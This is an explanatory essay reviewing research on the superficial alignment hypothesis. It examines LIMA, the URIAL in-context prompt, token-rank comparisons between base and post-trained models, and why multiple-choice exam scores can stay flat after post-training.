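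A judge may also miss factual errors. In one conversation the team published, a user asked LIMA to rewrite an essay about the Apollo 11 landing. LIMA wrote that Buzz Aldrin stepped onto the Moon and Neil Armstrong followed a few moments later, reversing their order. It had mentioned Armstrong's "famous first step" earlier in the same conversation, so it evidently had the relevant information and failed to use it. An exam question about who walked on the Moon first might or might not reveal such an error, and a reader who enjoyed the essay could easily overlook it.

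Zhou and colleagues name two limits. Writing and selecting good examples takes a lot of mental effort, which makes the method hard to scale up. LIMA is also less robust than commercial models, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often lead to a weak response. The second limit matters for the hypothesis. If larger post-training mainly makes good responses more reliable, a defender can call that elicitation, but then a few examples suffice only if "suffice" allows for less reliable responses.

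### Three examples and no training

LIMA changed the model's parameters, so fine-tuning could have taught it something beyond style. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, ruled this out by leaving the parameters unchanged and using a prompt instead. They had compared base and post-trained models token by token and found that the models differed mostly in stylistic words, which suggested that a prompt might supply what was missing. They called the prompt URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment".

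The URIAL prompt begins with instructions that describe a helpful and honest assistant whose answers are well structured, detailed and engaging. Next come three questions with sample answers, about how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can obtain a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. The user's question comes last, and the base model continues the text by answering it. The prefix is 1,011 tokens and stays the same for every question.

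"Restyled" refers to the answers. Lin and colleagues noticed that people often disliked a base model's responses even when they contained no factual errors, so they wrote answers that resemble ChatGPT's: a friendly opening, a numbered list with labeled items where the question suits one, and a short summary. The answer to the torture question is a refusal with some constructive advice.

To test the prompt, the team assembled 1,000 instructions from existing datasets. GPT-4 rated responses to 800 ordinary instructions on five qualities, each from one to five. ChatGPT rated the safety of responses to the other 200, which were meant to provoke harmful answers. The table shows four of the six qualities and the average of all six.

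| Model and method | Helpful | Factual | Deep | Safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, question in a simple template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, examples in a plain style | 3.32 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B, examples retrieved for each question | 3.98 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (post-trained) | 4.10 | 4.26 | 3.91 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
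| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.18 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (post-trained) | 4.36 | 4.29 | 3.89 | 4.75 | 4.44 |

With URIAL, Llama-2-7B's average score rose from 2.90 to 4.33, close to the 4.47 of Meta's chat version. Mistral-7B with URIAL outscored its official fine-tuned version on all six qualities. Llama-2-70B with URIAL averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its chat version.

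Safety accounts for much of the rise in the 7B model's average, which is unsurprising because one of the three examples demonstrates a refusal. Excluding the safety score, the prompt raised the average from 3.16 to 4.34, compared with 4.36 for the chat version. So on the five qualities that GPT-4 rated, the prompt closed nearly the whole gap between the base model and a model trained with fine-tuning and RLHF.

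Among the prompts compared, examples in a plain style raised the average rating by only 0.28. Retrieving relevant examples from a collection of 800,000 helped more, but less than URIAL's fixed examples, which are usually unrelated to the user's question. This suggests that showing a base model how to respond improves ratings more than showing it related content. However, URIAL also adds written instructions, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the answers' style.

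The most useful result for explaining stable exam scores is the factual accuracy rating, which rose from 3.14 to 4.16 even though the model's parameters, and therefore its stored knowledge, had not changed. Without examples to follow, the base model may have produced fewer of the facts it had stored, since base models often repeat the question or invent new ones instead of answering. GPT-4 may also have rated responses as more accurate because they were confident and well organized. Under either explanation, a rise in judged accuracy after post-training is poor evidence that a model has learnt any facts.

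Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics, and agents that carry out tasks by interacting with software, and they don't recommend URIAL as a replacement for all post-training. In their results, the open models with URIAL matched OpenAI's on most subjects but were still weaker on coding, mathematics and science. These are also the areas where a judge or a program can most easily tell a correct response from one that only sounds good.

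### The missing exam scores

Both experiments relied on judges' ratings. Zhou and colleagues report no benchmark accuracy for LIMA in the main text, and Lin and colleagues used ratings by language models, which they checked against human opinion. Neither experiment shows the other half of the pattern, that multiple-choice scores stay flat when a model becomes a better assistant.

LIMA's omission of multiple-choice benchmarks is easy to criticise. Running MMLU or TruthfulQA would have cost little compared with human evaluation, which is among the most expensive ways to test a model. Without those scores, readers can't tell whether LIMA kept all of its base model's knowledge, lost some of it, or became better at using it. A defender might reply that MMLU measures capability, which nobody expects this kind of training to improve, and that human ratings are closer to what users care about.

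The reply reasonably defends how the team chose to measure quality, but it does little to support the hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts a flat MMLU score, so measuring the score would have been an easy way to test it. The result wasn't certain in advance, since an unsuitable fine-tuning dataset can lower a model's MMLU score considerably, as Wang, Ivison and colleagues found.

Unlike LIMA, URIAL leaves the base model's parameters frozen. The model's MMLU score with the usual five solved questions therefore cannot change, while its judged score with the URIAL prompt rises by almost half. This proves that the pattern can arise without any change in knowledge, but it doesn't show that the pattern arises this way in models that developers have post-trained, where the parameters do change.

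### Exam scores after 1,000 examples

In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on LIMA's examples, on all 52,000 of Alpaca's, and on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve the structure, style and detail of those 1,000 responses. In a final variant, they added random noise to the model's inputs during training, a technique called NEFTune that other researchers had found to improve chat models.

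The exam score in the table below averages MMLU and three other multiple-choice tests: ARC (school science), TruthfulQA, and Winogrande (common-sense questions about what a sentence refers to). The AlpacaEval score is the share of comparisons won against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Exam average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | – | – | 53.1% |
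| Alpaca, all | 52,000 | 2.74% | 3.74 | just over 53% |
| Alpaca, longest responses | 1,000 | 3.16% | 3.96 | about 54% |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 2.74% | 3.95 | 55.9% |
| Alpaca, longest responses, improved | 1,000 | 6.00% | 4.18 | 56.4% |
| The same, with NEFTune | 1,000 | 7.88% | 4.28 | 56.5% |

Training on LIMA's examples raised the exam average slightly, by 2.8 points, so at least for this model, the training did not damage performance on these tests. TruthfulQA may account for much of the gain. An eleven-point rise on that test alone would raise the four-test average by about 2.8 points, and Vicuna-7B's score on it had risen by nearly eleven points.

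The last two rows fit the superficial alignment hypothesis well. NEFTune raised the AlpacaEval win rate by almost a third and the exam average by 0.1 points. The improved responses are harder to interpret because they nearly doubled the win rate but also added about two points to the exam average, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo had been instructed to keep the same content. Zhao and colleagues suggest that detailed responses teach the model to follow the right steps for a task. They assume that all the models have the same factual knowledge because they share a base model, which is close to assuming the hypothesis. But their explanation is plausible, since 1,000 rewritten responses contain few facts that would help with these exams.

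The results also qualify LIMA's finding about quantity. With Llama-2-7B, LIMA's 1,000 examples and Alpaca's 52,000 produced identical win rates on AlpacaEval. With Mistral-7B, LIMA's examples produced a win rate of 6.76%, against 3.42% for Alpaca's. LIMA's careful selection by hand was evidently not essential, because GPT-4 preferred a model trained on Alpaca responses chosen only for their length to the one trained on LIMA's examples in 46.3% of comparisons, and preferred the LIMA model in 28.3%. The team's models still won when the other models' responses were about the same length, so they were not winning only because their responses were long.

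However, Zhao and colleagues report that *LIMIT* (2023), which fine-tuned MPT base models, found LIMA's examples less effective than Alpaca's on tasks that don't use a language model as the judge. This is compatible with the Llama-2-7B results, because the base models and the tests differ. Together, the findings suggest that a small dataset's effect on exam scores depends on the model and the data, though the Llama-2-7B results show no sign of a large effect in either direction.

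### Retesting URIAL

The same four researchers also retested URIAL in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024). They ran it on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up, and compared it with the post-trained versions that the models' developers had released. OpenAI gave them access to the base version of GPT-4.

| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: post-trained | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: post-trained |
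|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first answer, URIAL beat the post-trained version for only two of the nine base models the team tested, Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their original experiments. It trailed by 0.5 to 1.5 points for the other seven. On follow-up questions it trailed for every model, by four points for GPT-4. So Lin and colleagues' claim that a prompt can match post-training holds for a few models from 2023 and does not generalise well.

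This could mean that newer post-training teaches abilities that the base models lack, or that URIAL is a poor way to bring out the abilities they have. The follow-up scores partly support the second explanation, because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When the team extended the three examples to two exchanges each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and a variant with three more examples reached 6.71. The better of these prompts closed more than half the gap to the post-trained version's 7.73, and nobody knows how much further prompting could go. Prompting can prove that a model has an ability, but a failed prompt is only weak evidence that the ability is missing.

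The settings used to generate text had a large effect on the base model's scores. A model can always choose its most probable next token, or it can sample from the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling the amount of randomness. With no randomness and a penalty for repetition, the base model Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. With more randomness it did much worse, while the post-trained version scored about the same at every setting. Lin and colleagues used no randomness for any model, so the choice of temperature can't explain the rise in their ratings. But the result suggests that one effect of post-training is to make good responses reliable, so that choosing tokens at random rarely leads to a bad response.

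Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the URIAL prompt mattered. Leaving out the written instructions made little difference to the scores. Removing the three questions and keeping only their answers lowered Mistral-7B v0.2's score on first answers only slightly, from 6.99 to 6.94, compared with 6.52 with no examples. So most of the benefit came from seeing what an answer looks like, as the hypothesis would suggest. But content also mattered, because the score fell to 5.04, well below the score with no examples, when the team kept the questions but paired each with the wrong answer.

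The team then compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, using between 3 and 4,000 from the SkillMix dataset. On Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods gave almost identical scores for first answers up to about 50 examples. Prompting levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving beyond 50. The methods differed more on follow-up answers. Although SkillMix contains only single exchanges, fine-tuning on it raised Mistral's follow-up score almost to that of the official post-trained version, while prompting with it lowered the score below that of the unprompted base model.

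This result counts against the claim that a handful of examples is enough, because scores kept rising as the number of examples grew into the thousands, where Zhou and colleagues had found a plateau. It is less of a problem for the rest of the hypothesis. Four thousand examples are still very few, and none of them showed the model how to handle a follow-up question, so that ability probably came from pretraining.

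Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, independently tested URIAL on Llama-2-7B with two sets of open-ended questions. On 434 short questions about controversial topics, GPT-4 rated the base model's helpfulness at 2.21 out of five without examples and 4.00 with URIAL, compared with 4.78 for Meta's chat version. The corresponding ratings for factual accuracy were 2.30, 3.64 and 4.26. URIAL closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between the base model and the chat version on both measures, less than in Lin and colleagues' results. Average response length also rose, from 37 words for the base model to 203 with URIAL and 412 for the chat version.

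Lake and colleagues drew five responses to each question from the base model and compared them with a single response from the chat version. The chat version's longer response usually covered the useful information in all five, and what it left out tended to be unhelpful. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly argued for yes or for no, while the chat version mostly presented both sides. After post-training, a judge who reads one response therefore sees more of the model's knowledge, even if post-training added no new knowledge.

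Lake and colleagues then tried to make base models imitate the responses of particular post-trained models. They put the post-trained model's answers to other questions into the prompt, chose examples similar to the question at hand, and added hints about the content of the response. With the best combination of these techniques, the base model's responses were as similar to the post-trained model's as the post-trained model's responses were to one another. They think it is reasonable to say that a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently bring it out.

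The hints make this conclusion less secure. A prompt that hints at the content of the answer gives the base model part of what it would otherwise have to work out, and choosing that content may be one of the things post-training teaches. The result is most convincing for questions like those Lake and colleagues studied, which have many acceptable answers. They left coding tasks out of one of their two question sets because such tasks tend to have narrow solutions, so their result provides little evidence about gains in maths like those Olmo 3 made from preference tuning.

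## Token-by-token comparisons of base and post-trained models

A good prompt can make a base model respond like an assistant, but it doesn't show which parts of a response come from post-training. Before writing the URIAL prompt, Lin and colleagues investigated this by comparing base and post-trained models token by token. They consider the result more direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis than LIMA's, because it shows where post-training makes changes.

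### How the rank method works

The post-trained model first writes a complete response by greedy decoding, taking its most probable token at every step. At each position in the response, the researchers then give the base model the user's question and everything the post-trained model wrote before that position, and sort the base model's candidates for the next token from most to least probable. The base rank is the position of the post-trained model's chosen token on that list. Lin and colleagues call a position in the response unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or more.

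Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the chat model replies, "Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra." The ranks might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Great | question | ! | The | capital | of | Australia | is | Canberra | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rank | 45 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the ten positions are unshifted, one is marginal and one is shifted. The base model would have been very unlikely to open with "Great", but given that opening, it would have continued in much the same way and named the right city. This would suggest that the model learned the fact in pretraining and that the compliment came from post-training.

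Lin and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 instructions. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% of the chosen tokens were among the base model's top three. They also compared two models that had only supervised fine-tuning with their base models: a version of Vicuna with Llama-2-7B, and Mistral-7B-Instruct with Mistral-7B. They put the shifted share across the three pairs at 5% to 7%, but their conclusion gives 5% to 8%. The wider range fits the Llama-2 chat pair, for which 7.8% of the chosen tokens were outside the top three.

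The frequently shifted tokens were similar in all three pairs. Many were greetings and connecting words, such as "Hello", "Here" and "However", or parts of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In a response about a dog breed, the answer "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's size were unshifted. Shifts became rarer as a response went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chosen token's average rank in the base model was below five, and late in a response the base model often gave that token a probability close to 1.

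### Why few changed tokens can hide a large difference

Lin and colleagues infer that the knowledge in a chat model's responses comes mostly from the base model. But in their comparison, the base model only predicts each next token of text that the chat model has written. The two models differ far more when each answers alone, with GPT-4 rating the unprompted base model's answers much lower than the chat model's.

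The shared text gives the base model content and structure as well as a friendly tone. If the chat model lists five causes of a war, the base model's context contains the first four when it predicts the fifth, and already establishes that the response is a list of causes. In a maths solution, the shared text includes all the correct working so far. The method therefore measures how well a base model can continue a good response that another model has begun, which is easier than producing one from the start.

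Shifts may also become rarer later in a response because the base model has more of the chat model's text to imitate. The two models should then agree more often, even if they would have answered the question quite differently on their own.

Much of any text is also easy to predict. After "The capital of", almost any language model will predict a place name, and the second half of a long word usually follows from the first. If the base model in the example had given Sydney as the capital, only one more token in ten would have changed rank. A post-trained model could therefore correct many facts while the share of shifted tokens rose by only a few percentage points.

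Even models with very different knowledge can agree on most tokens. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from the same family. The two disagreed markedly on about 8% of tokens. This does not show that the smaller model has as much knowledge as the larger one, which has 13 times as many parameters.

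Common words would dominate the list of frequently shifted tokens even if many of the shifted positions held facts. "However" can shift in hundreds of responses, while the name of a particular city or chemical may appear in only one. To show that most shifts are stylistic, someone would have to classify all the shifted positions, including those with rare words.

### How small differences add up

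A shifted share of 7% sounds small, but a response contains many tokens. If each position shifted independently with a probability of 7%, a response of 200 tokens would have 14 shifts on average. The chance that it had none would be

0.93²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000005,

or about one in two million. Real shifts aren't independent, since they cluster near the start, so the exact figure shouldn't be taken seriously. But an early shift gives the base model more of the response in which to go its own way.

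With greedy decoding, the base model would diverge from the chat model even sooner, at the chat model's first token that the base model doesn't rank first. If 77.7% of tokens are unshifted and positions are again independent, the two models have about an 8% chance (0.777¹⁰) of writing the same first ten tokens. The true chance is probably lower because shifted tokens cluster early in the response.

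Differences in probability also accumulate when neither model changes its first choice. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, include a proof of the exact relation. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two models give to whole responses, and pₜ and qₜ their probabilities for the token at position t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, taken over text that the first model writes. Then

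D(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[D(pₜ‖qₜ)],

where E is the average over the text before position t. The divergence for a whole response is thus the sum of the average divergences at its positions. A divergence of only 0.05 per token comes to 10 over 200 tokens, so a typical response from the first model would be about 22,000 times less probable under the second (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000).

A single token can also decide whether a response is right. In a calculation, a minus sign in place of a plus can make every later line wrong. Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. The base model Mistral-7B, with the URIAL prompt, correctly gave the new name, while Mistral-7B-Instruct began its response with "No". Lin and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the model forget, though it may have retained the fact without using it. Either way, most of the tokens in "No, Facebook did not change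 its name" are easy to predict from the first.

Despite these objections, the rank method supports a narrower claim. If a base model ranks "Chihuahua" first before the text has named the breed, it must have learnt the association in pretraining, its only training. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that much of the content in ordinary chat responses was available to the base model from pretraining. This is relevant to exam scores because a multiple-choice test also gives both models the same text to continue. But the results can't show that the base model would have produced the same content alone, or that post-training added no facts or skills at the shifted positions.

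### Which tokens change in reasoning training

Lin and colleagues studied only chat models. Since 2025, researchers have made similar comparisons for models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training clearly raises exact-match scores, so these models are a harder test of the claim that post-training changes only style.

Reasoning training by reinforcement learning changes even fewer tokens than chat training. Meng and colleagues studied two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with SimpleRL and the other with DAPO, which allows larger changes. Like Lin and colleagues, they used the trained model's responses as the shared text, but they compared full probability distributions instead of ranks. The distributions were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Yet SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy on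 AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, and DAPO raised it to 45%.

*RAST* (2025) reports similar agreement. A 32B base model, given the text of its reinforcement-trained version, reproduced 95% of that version's tokens.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) reversed the rank method in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They had the base model write the solution and recorded which token the trained model preferred at each position. Across four pairs of models and 500 competition problems, the two models' first choices differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's choice ranked about second on average in the base model's list. Akgül and colleagues write that it was never outside the top five, but their figures show exceptions at up to 0.12% of positions.

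The base model wrote the text here, so the trained model could not steer the text towards a good answer. The trained model still agreed with at least 96% of the tokens in the base model's solutions, which were wrong more often than its own. The models evidently agree more when they are given the same text, whichever of them wrote it.

In Akgül and colleagues' experiment, the changes fell mostly where the base model was uncertain, with its probability divided among several tokens. Meng and colleagues found the same for SimpleRL, but DAPO also changed some tokens the base model had been confident about. Most of the unchanged positions were easy ones, and many held numerals, operators and other routine mathematical notation.

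Supervised fine-tuning changes far more than reinforcement learning does. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 42,000 examples of written reasoning, the differences were larger and continued throughout the response. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) gives a case study in which reinforcement learning shifted 15 tokens on a reasoning question and 14 on another kind of question, while supervised fine-tuning shifted 390 and 158. These are single examples, and some of the gap may come from longer responses, but they agree with Meng and colleagues' broader measurements.

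The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has gained. Chat training changed Llama-2-7B's first-choice token at 22.3% of positions, while Akgül and colleagues' models became more accurate at mathematics with changes at no more than 4% of positions. The difference is large, although the two figures come from different tasks and different shared texts.

### Swapping only the tokens that differ

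Meng and colleagues tested whether the few changed tokens cause the gain in accuracy. They had the base model write a solution, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' next-token distributions differed by more than a set threshold. After a limited number of swaps, the base model completed the solution without further swaps. They also ran the reverse experiment, putting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions. The counts below exclude swaps in which both models supplied the same token.

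| Exam and training method | Direction of the swap | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
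| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |

Swapping fewer than 40 tokens per response was enough to produce or remove SimpleRL's whole advantage. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so the gain did not come from any single token. A human reader would often have considered the base model's substitute interchangeable with the original token, but the solutions still went wrong.

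Part of this result follows from the design. Akgül and colleagues used greedy decoding and let the trained model replace every token on which the two models disagreed. This produces the same text the trained model would have written alone, so its accuracy was guaranteed to match the trained model's exactly. Meng and colleagues' result is more informative because they limited the number of swaps, so the base model had to finish the solution without help.

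*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared several rules for choosing which of the base model's tokens to replace with the trained model's. The best rule picked tokens that training had made much less probable, and it reached the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 after replacing about 10% of tokens. Replacing tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly, so the improvement depends on which tokens the trained model supplies as well as how many.

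Shen and colleagues made the same check with their 0.6B base model and 8B reasoning model. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the base model's accuracy rose from 13.0% to 29.1% when the larger model chose about 4% of the tokens, at points of strong disagreement. Letting the larger model choose a random 25% of tokens raised accuracy only to 26.4%. When it chose about 13% of the tokens, at well-placed points, accuracy reached 52.4%, higher than the 43.4% of the 0.6B model's own reasoning version. The larger model evidently contributed more than post-training had given the small one, so this isn't a clean test of what the small base model could already do.

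Swaps also add information from the trained model, which limits what they can prove about the base model. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten choices between two tokens would be enough to specify it. There is no sign that the swapped tokens encode the answer this way, and most numerals didn't change. But 38 well-chosen tokens can still provide a lot of guidance. The experiments show that the base model can carry out the steps between swaps, while the trained model supplies the direction at each swap.

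Akgül and colleagues tried to reduce that contribution by using only the base model's uncertainty to decide where to swap tokens. This worked well and, for one of the 7B pairs, matched the trained model's accuracy. The trained model still supplied the tokens, so the test shows that a base model's uncertainty can locate the important decisions, but not that the base model can make them.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) steered base models by adjusting their internal activity while they wrote, without using any tokens from the better model. When the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76% of the gap between it and the base model. Steering worked less well when the reasoning model had learnt from another model's written reasoning, and the paper concludes that such models had acquired or substantially refined ways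 of reasoning that steering couldn't reproduce.

### Whether the changed tokens are still a matter of style

Some of the words that change in reasoning training would fit on Lin and colleagues' list. Shen and colleagues found that planning words, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "But", made up 1.9% of the base model's text but 33.3% of the tokens the larger model supplied. *RAST* found especially large differences at words like "check". Like "However", these are connecting words that contain no facts about mathematics.

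Unlike a greeting, words such as "Wait" and "But" can change the answer a model reaches. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a problem asks for the total number of goals in a football match and describes each team's second-half goals relative to the other team's goals or its own first-half goals. The base model gave the answers 42 and 13.5, then repeated itself without stopping. When the larger model inserted these words, the base model went back to the ambiguous sentence, worked out which team it referred to, and reached the correct total of 16. The base model was able to make this check but didn't start it until the words were inserted.

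Planning words don't account for all the differences either. Shen and colleagues roughly classified two-thirds of the supplied tokens as part of carrying out a solution. The changed tokens that Meng and colleagues found included fragments of equations and ordinary words such as "the", which changed in some contexts and stayed the same in most others. A list of words can't establish whether a change is stylistic, because the same word can affect only the style of one sentence but the choice of what to do next in another.

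A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a base model learns to write careful, self-checking solutions in pretraining, as one format among many, and that reinforcement learning only teaches it to prefer that format. The ranks partly support this, because the trained model's choices were nearly always among the base model's top candidates. But a highly ranked token can still be improbable. If the first candidate has a probability of 98%, the second can have at most 2%, and the base model will almost never produce a solution that depends on many such second choices.

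*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* describes an experiment in which a 7B model was trained on maths problems while a filter kept it from sampling its least likely tokens. Even a mild filter, which left tokens covering 95% of the probability at each step, substantially reduced the gain from training. So part of the gain seems to depend on tokens that the base model would rarely have sampled.

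## Why a change of style could leave multiple-choice accuracy flat

The few tokens that reasoning training changes can decide whether a model solves a maths problem. But on a multiple-choice test, post-training can change every probability the model assigns without changing its score. The superficial alignment hypothesis relies on this to explain flat exam scores.

### Only the top option counts

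When a test compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, the most probable one counts as the model's answer. Its exact probability doesn't affect the score, and neither do the probabilities of tokens other than these four. Accuracy can therefore change only if post-training changes which letter is most probable on some questions.

On a question whose correct answer is B, a base model might give B a higher probability than any other letter but give 40% of its total probability to tokens that aren't letters, perhaps because it could start a sentence or write another question. The table uses invented numbers to show this model and two possible results of post-training.

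| Model | A | B | C | D | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| After learning to reply with a letter | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 |
| After also becoming more confident | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the second row, the stray 40% is divided among the four letters in proportion to the probability each already had. The third row squares the second row's probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which researchers call sharpening. B has the highest probability in all three rows, although that probability rises from 0.30 to 0.75.

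Both changes follow the same formula. If an option's probability is p before post-training and p′ afterwards, and

p′ = c × p^β,

with the same positive c and β for every option in a question, then the options stay in the same order. The factor c moves probability onto the letters or away from them, and β sharpens the probabilities if it is above 1 or flattens them if it is below 1. Accuracy stays the same even if c and β differ from one question to the next. A model could become far more willing to answer, and far more confident, with no change in its exam score.

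This explanation is weakest where it assumes that c and β are the same for every option. Under the hypothesis, post-training leaves knowledge almost unchanged, but it could still favor one of the four letters. If tuning tripled the weight of A in the second row, A would have 0.51 against B's 0.50 before rescaling, and the model would get the question wrong without having lost any facts. Such biases do occur. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) note in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that smaller models are particularly prone to choosing A. So the hypothesis predicts a flat score only if we also assume that a change of style affects the options about equally, or that the questions the model gains and loses balance out. The flipped answers that Harmon and colleagues counted show that post-training does change the top option on some questions.

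A change of style can also favour one option because of its wording, as may have happened with Vicuna on TruthfulQA. OpenAI reports that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the same test, but improved greatly after RLHF. In one published example, GPT-4 chose "Yes, you can teach an old dog new tricks" over the proverb that says the opposite. OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so part of the improvement may come from training on them. MMLU's options are usually worded alike, so a change of style is less likely to favour one of them.

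*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) comes close to testing sharpening by itself. It tested models on MMLU after they had overfitted a collection of fiction, which made their predictions much sharper. Fiction presumably teaches very little about the exam's subjects or format. Accuracy fell by about one point for the DeepSeek models, by six for the base version of Llama 3.1 and by five for its instruction-tuned version. Even such drastic training left most of the score intact, but the losses for Llama show that real fine-tuning doesn't follow the formula exactly.

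### Confidence can change while accuracy does not

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that options it gives a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. OpenAI checked this on a subset of MMLU by grouping the answer options by the probability GPT-4 gave them and computing the share of correct options in each group. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

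Sharpening would have this effect. Suppose the model in the table's second row is calibrated, so that B is right on half of all questions with these probabilities. After sharpening, the model gives B 75%, but B is still right on only half of these questions, so accuracy stays at 50% and the model's confidence is now 25 points too high.

OpenAI's calibration result fits this account but doesn't prove it, because flattened probabilities would also harm calibration. The result also comes from MMLU questions, while the exam averages that were equal before and after RLHF come from other questions, on which GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. Still, the calibration result is evidence against one simple explanation of the flat exam average, that RLHF hardly changed how GPT-4 handles multiple-choice questions. RLHF changed the model's probabilities considerably, at least on the MMLU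 questions.

Sharpening can raise a score if the model draws its answer at random according to its probabilities. With the calibrated model in the second row, the chance that a randomly drawn answer is correct is

0.17² + 0.50² + 0.20² + 0.13² ≈ 34%.

If the model draws its answer from the third row instead, while the chance that each option is correct stays the same, the result is

(0.17 × 0.08) + (0.50 × 0.75) + (0.20 × 0.12) + (0.13 × 0.05) ≈ 42%.

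An evaluator who samples answers would report a gain of eight points for a model that ranks the options exactly as before, while one who takes the top option would report 50% before and after post-training.

### When the hypothesis predicts a rise

The argument so far covers tests that read probabilities directly. If the model has to write its answer, a program must also find the answer in the text. The score is then roughly

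score = parse rate × accuracy when parsed,

where the parse rate is the share of responses in which the program finds an answer. Suppose a base model is right in 60% of the responses that the program can read, but the program can read only 70% of them. The score is 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. If post-training raises the parse rate to 99%, the score becomes 59%, a gain of 17 points with no new knowledge. (This assumes that the questions with readable responses are no easier than the others.)

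The hypothesis predicts that post-training will raise the score of a base model that often fails to produce a readable answer, so a flat score in that case would need explaining. Solved examples in the base model's prompt should remove most of the gain. Two evaluators testing the same pair of models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether post-training raises exam scores if only one of them included the examples.

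Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, show how large such gains can be. They prepare every model for a test in the same two steps. First, a short run of reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer teaches the model the format. A second run then uses the test questions without their answers and rewards the model for giving its own most common answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the score of a 3B Llama base model from 0.6% to 40.5%. On a test of clinical diagnosis from patient records, the small model Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%.

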